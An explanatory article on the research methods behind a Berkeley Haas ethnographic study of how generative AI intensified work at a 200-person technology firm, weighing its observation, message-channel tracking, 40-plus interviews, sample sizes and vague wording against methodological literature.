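# Fieldwork Design of the Berkeley Haas Study of Generative AI at a 200-Person Technology Firm

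## What is the study, and what has been published from it?

From April to December 2025, Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan of the Haas School of Business at the University of California, Berkeley, studied how generative AI (software that produces text or code on request) was changing working habits at an American technology company of about 200 people. In *AI Doesn't Reduce Work*, published in Harvard Business Review on 9 February, Ranganathan and Ye (2026) reported that the tools had not reduced work at the firm but had "consistently intensified it". The American Association for Physician Leadership also publishes a syndicated copy under the same title.

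That result goes against the usual reason for buying such tools, which is that they take over routine drafting, summarising and debugging and leave people time for better work. Much of the other research on AI at work uses questionnaires or software records, whereas Ye spent months at the firm watching people and talking to them. The result's reliability depends on how she and Ranganathan did this fieldwork, which they have described only in two sentences in the magazine and one long answer in an interview.

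### The researchers, the firm and the question

Ye is a doctoral student at Haas, due to finish in 2028. Laura Counts, who interviewed her for the school, presents the project as Ye's study with Ranganathan as co-author, although the magazine article lists Ranganathan first. Ye uses "I" when she describes being on site and conducting the interviews, while the article uses "we" throughout, so Ye probably did most or all of the fieldwork. Neither account makes clear whether Ranganathan also visited the firm.

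Ranganathan is an associate professor who joined Haas in 2021 after six years at Stanford, according to ExpertFile, a directory of academics. It lists work and technological change among her fields. She has a doctorate in management from MIT. An older profile, VoxDev's *Aruna Ranganathan*, describes research on people in low-income occupations in developing countries, combining field experiments and quantitative designs with ethnography and interviews. An American software office is a change of setting for her, but she is still observing and interviewing people at work. The pair's publications so far do not include the experimental half of her usual approach.

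The researchers do not name the firm. They say that it has staff in engineering, product, design, research and operations, and that it paid for AI subscriptions without requiring anyone to use them. They do not say what it sells, how old it is, how business was going in 2025 or which AI tools people used. Ethnographers often promise anonymity in return for access, so these omissions are normal, but they prevent outsiders from checking whether there was a product deadline or a round of layoffs during the fieldwork, either of which would also make people work harder.

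Ye says the researchers began with no fixed hypothesis about whether AI adds work or removes it. She told Counts that they wanted to understand how it was shaping everyday practice, and that as she watched and talked to people, she noticed a pattern in how much effort they were putting in that did not fit the dominant story about AI. Social scientists call this approach inductive, because the researcher starts with a topic and develops a claim from what they observe. An observer could notice engineers repairing code that designers had started, but a questionnaire about hours saved, drafted in early 2025, would probably not have covered it.

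The open start partly answers the suspicion that Ye and Ranganathan went looking for overwork, though the only evidence for an open start is Ye's own account, which she gave after the article was published. A drawback is that the study had no stated prediction for its results to contradict. The pattern came from the same observations that now support it, so it is a hypothesis that has not yet been independently tested.

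### Kinds of evidence, and the word "intensification"

Ethnography is research in which an observer spends a long time in a setting and records what people do and say there. The observer sees work as it happens, including the parts that nobody would think to mention. A semi-structured interview has planned topics, but the interviewer can also follow up on what the person says. For example, if an engineer mentions that a colleague's AI-written code took all afternoon to fix, the interviewer can ask more about it.

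Survey researchers put the same questions to many people, often a sample that represents a whole population, and count the answers. This lets them estimate how common something is across many workplaces, which an ethnographer at one firm cannot do. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) used a nationally representative survey to measure which workers use generative AI and for which tasks. They found it in many occupations, but in most of those fewer than half the workers used it.

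Activity logs, or telemetry, are automatic records of software use, such as time spent in an application or messages sent. The workplace-software company ActivTrak analysed these records for 9,140 knowledge workers at 467 companies. AI users' workdays spanned 8.4 to 9.1 hours on average, compared with 7.6 for non-users, according to Tech Times' *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026). Logs can time a workday to the minute, but they don't record why it was long.

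Work intensification means that the same person does more work, or denser work. Ranganathan and Ye use the term for the whole pattern they found and don't formally define it. In their summary it has three parts: a faster pace, a broader scope of tasks, and work that extends into more hours of the day. One part can occur without the others. Someone who sends one prompt over lunch and another at nine in the evening has spread work over more of the day, perhaps without working longer in total. Someone else may complete twice as many tasks between nine and five without working later.

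Retellings tend to omit this distinction. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time*, for example, reports that employees "worked more hours after adopting AI". This claim is stronger than the original and would require a count of the hours worked, which Ranganathan and Ye do not give.

### Three forms and a cycle

The authors divide intensification into three forms, and each asks something different of the fieldwork.

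Task expansion means that people take on work that others used to do or that nobody would have done. Product managers and designers at the firm began writing code, and researchers took on engineering tasks. This created extra work for engineers who had not sought it. They spent more time reviewing and correcting what colleagues had made with AI, coached those who were "vibe-coding" (building software by describing it to an AI in ordinary language), and finished other people's partly completed pull requests, which are code changes submitted for inclusion in a shared project. Ranganathan and Ye add that workers also absorbed tasks that might once have justified a new hire. To support these claims, the researchers need to know who did what before and after AI was introduced. They also need to show that the total amount of work increased, because moving a task from an engineer to a designer does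 not by itself add work.

When boundaries blur, work enters breaks, evenings and early mornings. People prompted AI at lunch, in meetings or while a file loaded, and some described sending a "quick last prompt" before leaving their desks so that the AI could work while they were away. The researchers attribute this to two things: AI had made tasks easy to start, and typing a line to a chatbot felt more like chatting than working. Some workers realised only later that their breaks no longer refreshed them. An observer in the office cannot see someone prompting AI at home at night, so evidence of evening work has to come from interviews or from the firm's internal communication channels, which the researchers also followed.

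The remaining form, multitasking, means keeping several AI-assisted tasks going at once. Workers wrote code by hand while AI produced an alternative version, ran several AI agents (programs that carry out steps on their own) in parallel, or revived jobs they had long put off. Having a "partner" gave them a feeling of momentum, but they also had to switch attention, check outputs and juggle a growing number of open tasks. The strain is harder to observe than the switching between tasks, and since Ranganathan and Ye report no measurement of it, they presumably rely on what people told them.

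The magazine article then describes a self-reinforcing cycle. AI speeds up certain tasks, and people come to expect speed. Faster work makes them rely on AI more, which leads them to attempt a wider range of things, and their work becomes larger and denser. These expectations did not necessarily come as demands from managers; they grew out of what people saw around them. Ye gave Counts a shorter version, in which greater capability increases output, more output raises expectations, and higher expectations press people to expand their work further. Her version states how the cycle repeats, while the article stops at more and denser work and leaves that step implied.

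The cycle is the article's hardest claim for this design to support, because it concerns both cause and order in time. To establish it, the researchers would have to see expectations rise after output did, and reliance on AI rise after expectations, in the same people or teams. Eight months on site is long enough to observe some of this. The article describes the cycle in three sentences and illustrates it with one engineer's remark, so readers cannot tell from it whether Ye's notes contain such sequences.

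That engineer is the only participant whom the authors quote at any length. The engineer says people expect AI to save them time, but then they "just work the same amount or even more." Working "the same amount" is a weaker claim than the article's title, because it means only that AI didn't save the expected time. It would be intensification only if the same hours now held more work.

Ranganathan and Ye also discuss burnout, bad decisions, errors and staff turnover. They mostly write that intensification *can* lead to these problems, although in one sentence they state outright that its cumulative effect is fatigue and burnout. The effects they report from the firm itself are milder, with people feeling busier, under more pressure and less rested after breaks. Ranganathan and Ye give no burnout scores, error counts or resignation figures. The summary line that accompanies the article omits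 their caution and lists "cognitive fatigue, unsustainable hours, and other problems" among the study's findings. They close by advising companies to adopt an "AI practice" of deliberate pauses, better-sequenced work and protected time for human contact, but do not report that anyone at the firm tried it.

### The published record

Two texts with the researchers' own words are public: the Harvard Business Review article and a question-and-answer piece in which Counts interviewed Ye. The interview is the better source on the fieldwork, and it includes an observation that the article only hints at. People spoke of momentum and new capability when they talked about particular moments of prompting and experimenting, but when they described their work as a whole, some of that enthusiasm gave way to feeling stretched and less able to disconnect. Ye says this surprised her most. It also matters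 for method, because a researcher who asked only about particular moments, or only about work over a longer period, would have missed the contrast.

No working paper, conference paper or journal article from the project seems to have appeared by early December 2026, though a talk at one of the year's conferences may have been missed. People who cite the study still cite the Harvard Business Review article. *What Capital After Labor?* (2026), a June paper on AI and the returns to talent, cites it, and Tech Times was still describing the same eight-month ethnography in November.

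The authors call the work "in-progress research". The fieldwork ended in December 2025 and the article came out within about ten weeks, so what remains is presumably the analysis and writing. Ten weeks is not long for eight months of notes and more than 40 interviews, but ethnographers usually analyse as they go, and Ye says the pattern began to emerge while she was still observing.

The label means that readers lack most of what they would use to judge the work. Harvard Business Review is an edited magazine for managers. Its article has no methods section or data table and was not peer reviewed, a process in which independent specialists read a manuscript and can demand changes or reject it. The article uses words such as "many", "some" and "several" where an academic paper might give counts. The "many workers" who felt more pressure than before they used AI could be a dozen of the people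 Ye interviewed or nearly all of them. The word "consistently" in the headline claim is also vague.

Preliminary work can include more detail than this. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, which issued the survey paper by Bick and colleagues, describes its working papers as preliminary materials meant to draw discussion and criticism. But that paper lists its funders and the dates of its first and current versions, and it identifies the survey behind its numbers, so other economists have something to criticise. *The (State–Private) Ties That Bind* (Ranganathan and Doering, 2026), a 31-page article in *Sociology of Development*, is an example of finished work in Ranganathan's own field. It uses ethnographic observation, interviews and some survey data to explain why a crafts park planned by Indian bureaucrats failed. A paper of that length on the AI study could report the hours of observation,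 how interviewees were chosen and the cases that did not fit. Until one exists, the magazine article is best read as a first report from qualified researchers whose evidence no outsider has been able to examine. The three forms may still change as the analysis continues.

The study is also easy to misstate because so little has been published about it. In *AI Doesn't Reduce Work*, a note published the day the article appeared, Willison (2026), a widely read software developer, calls the project a "study of 200 employees", but 200 is the size of the firm's whole staff. *In the workforce, AI is having the opposite effect*, a Fortune report from the next day (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), is more accurate, describing 40 interviews at an unnamed 200-person firm. If each of the 40-odd interviews was with a different person, Ye spoke at length to about a fifth of the staff. She and Ranganathan have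 not said how many of the others she observed.

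## What did the researchers do at the firm from April to December 2025?

Ranganathan and Ye drew on observation at the firm's office, on its internal communication channels and on more than 40 interviews. They list these three sources in one sentence of the magazine article, which the American Association for Physician Leadership reprints. Ye told Counts more about the observation and interviews but did not mention the channels, so the only public account of that source is the article's phrase "tracking internal communication channels".

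### Two days a week on site

The researchers observed in person two days a week. Ye told Counts that she watched people work and noted how they structured their days and moved between tasks, which tools they used for which kinds of work, and how those tools fitted into their routines. She also attended meetings and joined in everyday conversation, where she could hear whether colleagues treated AI as normal or argued about it.

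Much of this is hard to learn without observing people at work. A programmer might read a colleague's document while an AI agent runs in another window, glance at the agent every few minutes, and probably not remember the glances by evening. An observer at the next desk can count them and see what work they interrupted.

Neither researcher has published the number of days or hours spent at the firm. Two days a week for eight months, or about 35 weeks, comes to at most 70 days, and holidays or illness would lower that. If every visit lasted eight hours, Ye spent at most 560 hours in the office. Over the same period, 200 full-time employees would have worked roughly 280,000 hours, so someone who watched one person at a time would have seen about one hour in 500. Attending meetings would raise that share, because an observer there sees many people at once, and so would any visits Ranganathan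 made herself.

Seventy days of observation is far too little to measure how much everyone worked, but it is reasonable for learning what kinds of things went on. Because the days were spread out, an observer still visiting in November could notice changes since April, such as designers starting to write code. A single 70-day stretch would have ended by July.

Ranganathan and Ye do not say whether they always visited on the same two days each week. Software teams often plan, review and release on set days, so an observer with a fixed schedule could see one of these activities every week and never see another. They also do not say how many of the staff worked from home. Even an observer looking over someone's shoulder can see that the person is typing to a chatbot without knowing why, or whether the task is part of that person's own job.

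The researchers could not have followed 200 people individually on this schedule, and they do not claim to have done so. The finding that "employees worked at a faster pace" is a judgement that two researchers reached from notes, messages and conversations. Willison's inaccurate phrase "study of 200 employees" might lead a reader to mistake it for an average of 200 measurements.

### The message channels

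"Tracking" the channels probably meant reading them much as an employee would, as ethnographers in offices usually do, since Ranganathan and Ye publish no message counts. At least one channel was probably on Slack, a workplace messaging service, because they report that engineers often helped colleagues "in Slack threads or quick desk-side consultations". They do not say whether they could read private groups and direct messages or only the channels open to all staff.

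Messages keep people's exact words with a date and time, including those sent in the evenings and on the three working days a week when the researchers were not in the office. If an engineer answers a question about a colleague's AI-written code at ten at night, the thread records the hour. Messages were the researchers' only source that could document evening work without relying on memory.

The Slack record would document only some of that work. A prompt that someone types into a chatbot at home doesn't appear in Slack. A reader can't tell from a message sent at 10 p.m. whether its sender spent two minutes on it from the sofa or was in a fourth hour of overtime. People also write with their colleagues in mind, so an engineer who has just lost an afternoon to someone else's code may still type "happy to help".

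### The interviews

Ye conducted the interviews with people in engineering, product, design, research and operations. She asked them to walk her through their workflows and then, in her words, "reflected with them on what changed after AI entered the picture". The topics included tasks they would once have left alone, how they divided their hours and how they felt when they stopped work.

Beginning with the workflow was sensible, because most people can describe how they built last week's feature more reliably than they can judge whether AI has made them productive. The later questions closely match the study's findings. Asking about new attempts would bring out task expansion, and asking about the end of the day would bring out fatigue. But the question about new attempts prompts examples of added work, and Ye mentions no matching question about tasks that people had dropped or now finished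 sooner. She may well have asked one and left it out of a summary for a general audience. Publishing the interview guide, the list of planned topics, would show whether she did.

Forty interviewees would be about a fifth of the staff, or eight people from each function if Ye spread them evenly. Software firms usually employ far more engineers than researchers, so an even spread would probably underrepresent engineers. If she interviewed some people twice, she covered less of the firm but could compare what an engineer told her in May with what the same engineer told her in November.

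For *Working with AI* (2026), economists at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, conducted 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. This breadth let them report a tendency across many employers toward few layoffs but reduced hiring. With little more than one interview per company, though, they could seldom check one person's account against a colleague's. Ye, by contrast, had dozens of interviewees in the same building, some of whom presumably worked on the same projects.

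### One repair, seen from every side

A constructed example shows why that matters. The people and times here are fictional, although Ranganathan and Ye report repairs of this kind.

On a Tuesday when Ye is in the office, a product manager wants customers to be able to sort their invoices by date. A year earlier she would have written a request and waited for an engineer. Now she describes the feature to an AI coding tool, tries the result and submits a pull request by 3 p.m. On Wednesday, when Ye is there again, an engineer reads the code and sees that it will fail for customers who bill in more than one time zone. He spends 20 minutes at the product manager's desk explaining the problem, then returns to the bug he had been fixing. On Thursday, when Ye is away, the product manager posts a new version in the team's channel, but it still fails. The engineer replies with some corrected lines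 at 4:50 p.m., and at 9:15 p.m. he writes that he has finished it himself.

Ye's notes would cover the afternoon of prompting and the visit to the desk, including the bug the engineer stopped working on to make that visit, but nothing from Thursday. The thread covers Thursday and gives times, but a researcher who had only the thread would think the repair consisted of two messages, and could not tell whether the engineer spent the hours between them working on the code or at dinner.

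Suppose Ye interviews both of them a month later. The product manager says, truthfully as far as she knows, that she built a feature in an afternoon without waiting for engineering. The engineer has forgotten this repair and says he seems to spend a lot of time on other people's code. A researcher who relied only on the product manager's interview would record time saved. Someone with the notes, the thread and both interviews could see that the feature took her afternoon and part of his week.

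Nobody would still know how long the engineer would have needed to write the feature himself from the start. Ye could ask him, but he could only guess. If it would have taken him a full day, AI saved engineering time here, even though it gave the product manager a new task.

### Why watch people and also ask them?

Becker and Geer (1957) made the classic argument for this kind of evidence in *Participant Observation and Interviewing*. They wrote that the fullest record of a social event includes observation of the event and of what happened before and after it, along with explanations from participants and onlookers at each stage. They used this record as a standard for seeing what other evidence lacks. By that standard, the product manager's interview is one participant's explanation, given afterwards.

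In *Talk Is Cheap*, the sociologists Jerolmack and Khan (2014) argued that researchers routinely commit an "attitudinal fallacy" by inferring what people do in a situation from what they say. Their oldest example is from the 1930s, when Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a young Chinese couple. In 251 visits to hotels, restaurants and campgrounds, one business refused them. When LaPiere asked the same proprietors six months later whether they would accept a Chinese guest, only one said yes. In a later study by Pager and Quillian, survey answers implied that employers would call back 61.7% of black applicants with criminal records, but employers called back 14.7% of such men when they applied.

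The proprietors and employers were answering questions about race, and about a guest or applicant who was not in front of them, which is not much like asking an engineer about the past week. Jerolmack and Khan also give a closer example, in which the sociologist John Dean asked factory workers how often they went to union meetings and observed who went. The workers exaggerated, and Dean concluded that they had instead reported how often they pictured themselves going. The people Ye asked about how they allocated their time may have done the same, overstating their hours if they thought of themselves as overloaded, or forgetting the prompts they sent in the evening if they prided themselves on leaving at five.

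Jerolmack and Khan accept interviewing, but they ask researchers who rely on it either to make clear that they are analysing what people say, or to show that such answers predict behaviour, as answers about voting do fairly well. They also repeat Becker and Geer's advice that when nobody can check an interview by observation, "conclusions should be limited to those matters the data directly describe." Prompting at home in the evening is one of those cases. Ye tells Counts as fact that people did this, but unless there is evidence of it in the channels, it is more careful to write that people said they did.

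Lamont and Swidler (2014), in *Methodological Pluralism and the Possibilities and Limits of Interviewing*, replied that whether talk matches behaviour is too narrow a test of interviews. Interviewers can learn about emotions, self-image and the meaning people give to their work, little of which is visible to an observer. Lamont and Swidler add that observers can misread even what they do see, because part of a person's situation, such as obligations to relatives or a prison record, lies outside the setting being observed. At a software firm, it might be a work visa that depends on the job or a child to collect at five. Two engineers who prompt through lunch look the same to an observer, but one may be enjoying herself too much to stop, while the other may be trying to go home on time. His working day would be denser but not longer, and Ye would have to ask him to find that out.

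Lamont and Swidler also acknowledge a weakness of interviews. People tend to give interviewers a coherent story, and when they recount their lives backwards from the present, events take on a direction they did not have at the time. An employee who says in November that the workload has climbed steadily since AI arrived may be making the year sound more orderly than it was.

*Interviews and Inference* (Tavory, 2020) includes another reply to Jerolmack and Khan in its summary of the debate, which is that talk is itself a kind of action. This fits the Berkeley study well. When a designer tells a meeting that she built a prototype over lunch, she is reporting what she did and also showing her colleagues how much a person can now do in that time. The researchers report that expectations of speed rose largely through what people saw around them, and an observer in that meeting could watch those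 expectations rise.

Each side of the debate is right about a different part of the findings. Ye could check claims about who writes code, who repairs it and who prompts AI at lunch by watching employees, at least during office hours. Only the workers can report whether they feel busier or less rested. The total amount of work is hard to establish either way, because no observer saw all of it and no employee could add it up from memory.

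Ye was surprised that people were enthusiastic about moments of prompting but weary of their work as a whole. Both feelings came from what people said, so she had not caught anyone saying one thing and doing another. Dean and his colleague William Foote Whyte, whom Jerolmack and Khan discuss, warned against looking for a person's "real" attitude beneath two such statements. They described a woman who tells an interviewer that she believes in careful budgeting, then buys a dress she hadn't planned for while shopping with a friend she feels competitive with. She sincerely believes in budgeting and also wants the dress. Similarly, an engineer can enjoy an hour with three agents running and still be worn out by Friday.

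In the magazine, though, Ranganathan and Ye present the contrast as a sequence in which the excitement of experimenting fades and workers then find that their workload has grown. To show this, they would need accounts from the same people at different dates, whereas the contrast Ye describes to Counts could appear in a single interview in the first month.

### AI use that people hide

Observation works best on things people do openly, but some workers hide their use of AI. Xia, Constantinides and colleagues (2026), in *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It*, interviewed 19 people in jobs such as law, accountancy, software and marketing between December 2024 and January 2025. Earlier researchers had attributed this hiding to shame or a wish for status, but Xia and colleagues found that professional pride was also a motive. Some interviewees saw the ability to remove the telltale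 signs of AI from their work as evidence of their expertise. People who hide how they use AI also cannot teach one another how to use it.

Hiding AI use may have been less common at the Berkeley firm, which paid for AI subscriptions and where people apparently prompted AI in meetings. But an employer's approval does not remove the motive that Xia and colleagues describe. A designer can be open about using AI and still rewrite a document until nobody can tell which paragraphs came from it. Ye would see the designer editing and, later, a finished document in the channel. She would miss some of the AI use and some of the work it caused, since removing the traces takes time.

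Interviews have an advantage here that Lamont and Swidler would recognise, because the 19 participants talked online to a researcher who had no connection with their employers. Employees at the firm knew Ye from the office and may have wondered whether their managers would hear what they told her. That could have made them more guarded, although months of acquaintance can also make people more willing to talk. Nineteen people from many different workplaces are too few to show how common concealment is anywhere, let alone at this firm, but their interviews do show that an observer cannot assume she sees all the AI use.

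### What the researchers have not disclosed

Xia and colleagues also show how much detail researchers can give about a small interview study. They recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and required participants to use generative AI at least weekly, mainly for work. They started with 25 eligible people and explain why they ended with 19. Most interviews lasted 50 to 60 minutes. They list the main interview topics, each participant's job and tools, and the size of each employer. A university ethics committee approved the work, the participants consented, and the researchers paid them £13 an hour.

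Ranganathan and Ye have so far published almost none of the equivalent details. Missing from their account are:

- the days and hours of observation, and how much of it each researcher did;
- the number of interviews in each function, their length, and whether anyone gave more than one;
- how they chose the people they watched and interviewed, and how many declined;
- which AI tools the staff used, and when the firm first paid for them;
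- the terms on which the firm let them in, and who consented to what.

Some of these gaps affect how reliable the findings are. If managers suggested whom to interview, or if Ye relied on volunteers, she may have heard mostly from people with strong feelings about AI. The date of the first subscriptions determines whether she saw any work at the firm before AI. If employees were already using the tools daily by April, everything she knows about the earlier period comes from what people told her or from old messages.

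American universities normally require an ethics board to review research of this kind, so one presumably reviewed this study. Consent is simple to obtain for an interview, because the person is present and can refuse, but harder to obtain for messages. A company can usually give researchers access to its message system, but an engineer who joined a channel two years earlier to discuss software releases did not agree, by joining, to appear in an ethnographer's notes. Ranganathan and Ye may have introduced themselves in every channel, asked each member individually or relied on the firm's permission. Their approach affects how to interpret the messages, because people who know that a researcher is reading a thread may complain less in it, or more.

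## How do field notes and interviews become findings?

Long fieldwork produces far more text than anyone could publish. In *Problems of Inference and Proof in Participant Observation*, Becker (1958) reported that he and his colleagues had about five thousand single-spaced pages of notes from their study of a medical school. Ranganathan and Ye condensed their material into three forms of intensification and a cycle, but they have not published their procedure. An outsider can only describe how researchers usually analyze such material and compare the published findings with that practice.

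### From notes to categories

Many researchers who start without a hypothesis use some version of grounded theory, which the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss introduced in their 1967 book *The Discovery of Grounded Theory*. They build an explanation up from notes and interviews, in roughly these steps:

1. The observer writes detailed notes on each visit, usually the same day, before she forgets who said what.
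2. She reads through the notes and interviews and gives each passage that seems to matter a short label, or code, such as "fixes a colleague's AI code".
3. Whenever she uses a label again, she compares the new passage with the old ones. An engineer who corrects one line and an engineer who rebuilds a whole feature may need different labels.
4. She groups related labels into a broader category.
5. She looks for passages that do not fit the category, and revises or drops it if she finds them.
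6. She decides whom to watch and what to ask next according to what is still unclear.

The steps overlap, and much of the analysis happens while the observer is still visiting. Becker gives an example from the medical school, where the researchers overheard a student call a patient a "crock". The researchers asked students about patients they had both seen, and learned that a crock was someone with many complaints but no disease that a doctor could find. They then investigated why students disliked such patients, and found that the students believed they were at medical school to practise on common illnesses, which crocks didn't let them do.

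Interview questions can also change during a study. *How many interviews do I need?* (Elmholdt and colleagues, 2026), a review of 562 interview-based studies in six management journals, gives the example of a credit union where staff kept saying that they felt like "part of the cops", so the researchers rewrote their questions to find out whether this mattered. If Ye worked this way, she probably asked more about effort and tiredness in November than in May. That would have helped her understand the pattern, but it would also make early and late interviews harder to compare, because people who complained in November may have had more encouragement to do so.

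Management researchers often present their findings in a format that Dennis Gioia and two colleagues set out in 2013. As Sustainability Methods' *Gioia Methodology* explains, the analysis has two levels. At the first, researchers stay close to the participants' own terms and compare what different people said at different times. At the second, they use earlier research to help determine whether those terms suggest themes that could explain what is happening. A paper in this format usually includes a diagram that links participants' phrases to the researchers' themes, so readers can distinguish the participants' language from the researchers' interpretation.

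### An illustration with three published phrases

The American Association for Physician Leadership's copy of the magazine article contains a few short phrases in quotation marks that appear to be workers' own words. The table shows the procedure applied to three of them. The labels and alternative groupings are illustrative, since Ranganathan and Ye have not published theirs.

| Worker's phrase | Possible label | Form in the article | Another possible grouping |
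|---|---|---|---|
| "just trying things" | attempts unfamiliar work as an experiment | task expansion | work that people play down |
| "quick last prompt" | sets AI going before leaving the desk | blurred boundaries | work that people play down, or multitasking |
| "handle them" | revives a postponed task and gives it to AI | multitasking | task expansion |

"Just" and "quick" both make a piece of work sound too small to count. A researcher who noticed this could group the first two phrases in a category about how people play down what they do with AI. Ranganathan and Ye make a similar point when they write that prompting during breaks rarely felt like extra work, but they did not make it one of their forms. If they had, the main finding might have been that people lose track of how much they are doing, and the next step would have been to compare workers' estimates of their day with what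 an observer saw.

Task expansion and multitasking overlap in the published scheme. Task expansion includes work that people would once have "outsourced, deferred, or avoided entirely", and multitasking includes "reviving long-deferred tasks" in the background. A postponed job that someone finally hands to an AI agent fits both, so anyone counting examples of each form would need a rule for such cases.

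The "quick last prompt" could even count against the authors' interpretation, because someone who sends one before lunch may be handing work over and then taking an undisturbed break. She loses part of that break if she spends it wondering what the AI has produced or comes back early to look. Ye could have seen which happened, at least in the office, but the article does not describe what people did after sending the prompt.

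### Are 40 interviews enough?

Qualitative researchers usually judge whether they have enough interviews by saturation, the point at which further interviews add no new themes. Glaser and Strauss used the term more strictly. They required a researcher to keep looking for new variations of each category until no more turned up, and then move on to other groups of people. Most later researchers use the looser meaning.

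In *How Many Interviews Are Enough?*, Guest, Bunce and Johnson (2006) tested the looser version on 60 interviews with women in Ghana and Nigeria, 30 in each country. Nearly all the women were sex workers, and the interviews covered how people talk about sex and how honestly they answer researchers' questions. The team analysed the transcripts in batches of six and recorded every new code. The 30 Ghanaian interviews produced 109 codes, of which 80 (73%) had appeared after six interviews and 100 (92%) after twelve. The 30 Nigerian interviews added only five. Of the 36 most common codes across all 60 interviews, 34 had appeared in the first six interviews.

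Hennink and Kaiser (2022), in *Sample sizes for saturation in qualitative research*, reviewed 23 articles on saturation, 17 of which used real data. Excluding a few extreme cases, the interview studies reached saturation after 9 to 17 interviews, with an average of 12 or 13. However, most of this research was about health and involved people who had a lot in common, such as patients with the same disease. In one of the reviewed studies, which was about HIV care, nine interviews were enough to identify 91% of the codes, but the researchers needed 16 to 24 before they stopped learning new things about what the codes meant.

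By these standards, 40 interviews are plenty for finding three broad themes at one firm. Guest and colleagues suggest that six may be enough for the most general themes. A fourth form of intensification as common as the other three would probably have come up in 40 conversations and eight months of observation.

Comparing job functions takes more interviews. Guest and colleagues recommend about twelve per group, which would mean 60 for the firm's five functions. An even split of Ye's interviews would give only about eight each. Eight designers would probably mention most of what designers commonly experience, but Ye could easily miss something that affects only a few. The finding about task expansion depends on this kind of comparison, because designers and product managers chose to take on new work, while engineers ended up with repairs they had not asked for. Eight interviews in operations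 might not be enough to tell whether staff there were affected in some third way, and the article gives no example identified as coming from operations.

Studying a narrower range of jobs makes it easier to interview enough people in each. Rosenthal and Iqbal (2026), in *Beyond the Org Chart*, studied a similar question at a large technology firm and interviewed 24 people, all in product-focused work. They had fewer interviews than Ye but probably more for each kind of job, although "product-focused" can also cover several occupations.

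There are two other reasons to apply the saturation figures cautiously. Guest's interviewers asked every woman the same main questions in the same order, and Guest and his colleagues warn that their result does not apply to unstructured, exploratory interviews, where new questions keep bringing new answers. Ye's semi-structured interviews fall in between. Saturation also doesn't show whether the interviewees were typical. If Ye had spoken only to AI enthusiasts, she might have stopped hearing anything new after ten interviews without learning what their sceptical colleagues thought.

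Forty interviews is an ordinary number in management research. Elmholdt and colleagues found a median of 46 in ethnographies and 42 in single-site studies, though the range across all designs was 2 to 682. They also found that 84% of the articles contained no explicit reason for the number, so it is normal even in leading journals that Ranganathan and Ye don't explain theirs. A couple of sentences can be enough of an explanation. In one study that Elmholdt and colleagues quote, the researchers were hearing no new themes by the 40th couple they interviewed, so they interviewed ten more couples to make sure and then stopped.

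### "Many", "some", "several" and "consistently"

Becker distinguishes between kinds of conclusions that need different amounts of evidence. One kind is that something happens. A few clear cases are enough to show that designers at the firm wrote code, and Ye spent enough time there to find them. Another kind is about how common something is, as when Ranganathan and Ye write that "many" workers prompted AI during lunch or in meetings. A third kind is a model of how several things affect one another, such as their self-reinforcing cycle, and it depends on the first two kinds.

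Becker accepts claims about how common something is that imply a number without giving one, which he calls quasi-statistics. For example, he might report that first-year students in medical fraternities usually sat together in lectures while others sat in looser groups. He wouldn't need to count the students if the difference was obvious to anyone in the room. "Many prompted AI during lunch" could be a quasi-statistic if Ye saw people doing it at most tables on most visits.

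"Many" is harder to interpret when it refers to what people said. In the American Association for Physician Leadership copy, for example, "many workers" report more pressure since they began using AI. Suppose 25 of the 40 interviewees said this. The other 15 might have told Ye that they felt no extra pressure, which would make them contrary cases. Or the subject might never have come up with them, and the true figure could be close to 40. Becker lists these as different grades of evidence. He also gives more weight to volunteered remarks than to answers to a direct question, because the question may put the idea into people's heads. In his example, a student's unprompted complaint about having too much to study is better evidence than a yes to an observer who asks whether the workload is too heavy.

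The article's wording is vaguest at its most important point. It attributes the finding closest to its title, that people felt more productive but no less busy, to "several participants", which normally means fewer than many. Ye similarly told Counts that a different tone "sometimes emerged" when people reflected on their work as a whole. Neither phrase fits well with the headline claim that AI tools "consistently intensified" work. If "consistently" means that work intensified for nearly everyone, "several" is a strange word for the people who noticed. It might instead mean that the pattern appeared in every function, or that it continued throughout the eight months. Each reading would need its own evidence, and the article does not make clear which one the authors intend.

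"Consistently" also implies that contrary cases were rare or absent, and Ranganathan and Ye describe none. An office of 200 people probably included a few who used AI to finish early and went home, or who tried it and gave up. Becker values such cases because they force the observer to improve the explanation. For example, a designer might use AI every day and still leave at five with no new tasks. If Ye learned that the designer's manager set her task list each Monday, the finding might become that AI adds work where people choose their own tasks. That would be more precise and more useful to an employer.

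Another kind of case to look for is a group that agrees to limit its work. Becker's medical students had more work than they could do, and they reached a shared understanding of how much they would do. Becker attributes this partly to how easily the whole class could talk to one another. A software team could also quietly agree not to answer code questions after six. The Berkeley Haas researchers report that expectations rose because of what colleagues saw of each other's work. A team that used the same visibility to hold the pace down would show that the cycle is avoidable.

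There are reasonable objections to demanding counts for everything. Elmholdt and colleagues worry that management researchers are drifting towards counting at the expense of detail. Guest and colleagues point out that in an open-ended interview, a person who doesn't mention something may still have experienced it. "Eleven of 40 mentioned evening work" could look exact but greatly understate how many people worked in the evening. Reporting how many people Ye asked about it, and how many raised it themselves, would avoid most of this problem.

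### What a full paper would show

A table of evidence would be the most useful addition. For each form of intensification, it could give several quotations or extracts from the notes, with the person's function, the month, and whether the evidence came from observation, messages or an interview. It should also show whether colleagues were present. Becker found that students could be idealistic about medicine when alone with him and cynical among their classmates, and he treated both as real. If Ye heard about tiredness only in private, while people in meetings were cheerful about AI, that would suggest the firm's culture discouraged complaint and might help explain how expectations rose without managers demanding more.

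Readers would also want to see the contrary cases and to know how the researchers settled disagreements over labels. One model is Guest's team, in which two analysts wrote a codebook that gave each code a definition, examples, and rules for when to use it and when not to. For every third interview, they measured their agreement with a kappa score, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when two people agree completely. When a code scored 0.5 or less, the team discussed it, revised the codebook and relabelled passages where necessary. The overall score was 0.82. In the Berkeley study, Ranganathan could label a sample of Ye's notes without seeing Ye's labels, and a "when not to use" entry would settle which code a revived task gets. Many ethnographers consider such scores too mechanical for field notes, and would instead describe the passages they disagreed about and what they decided.

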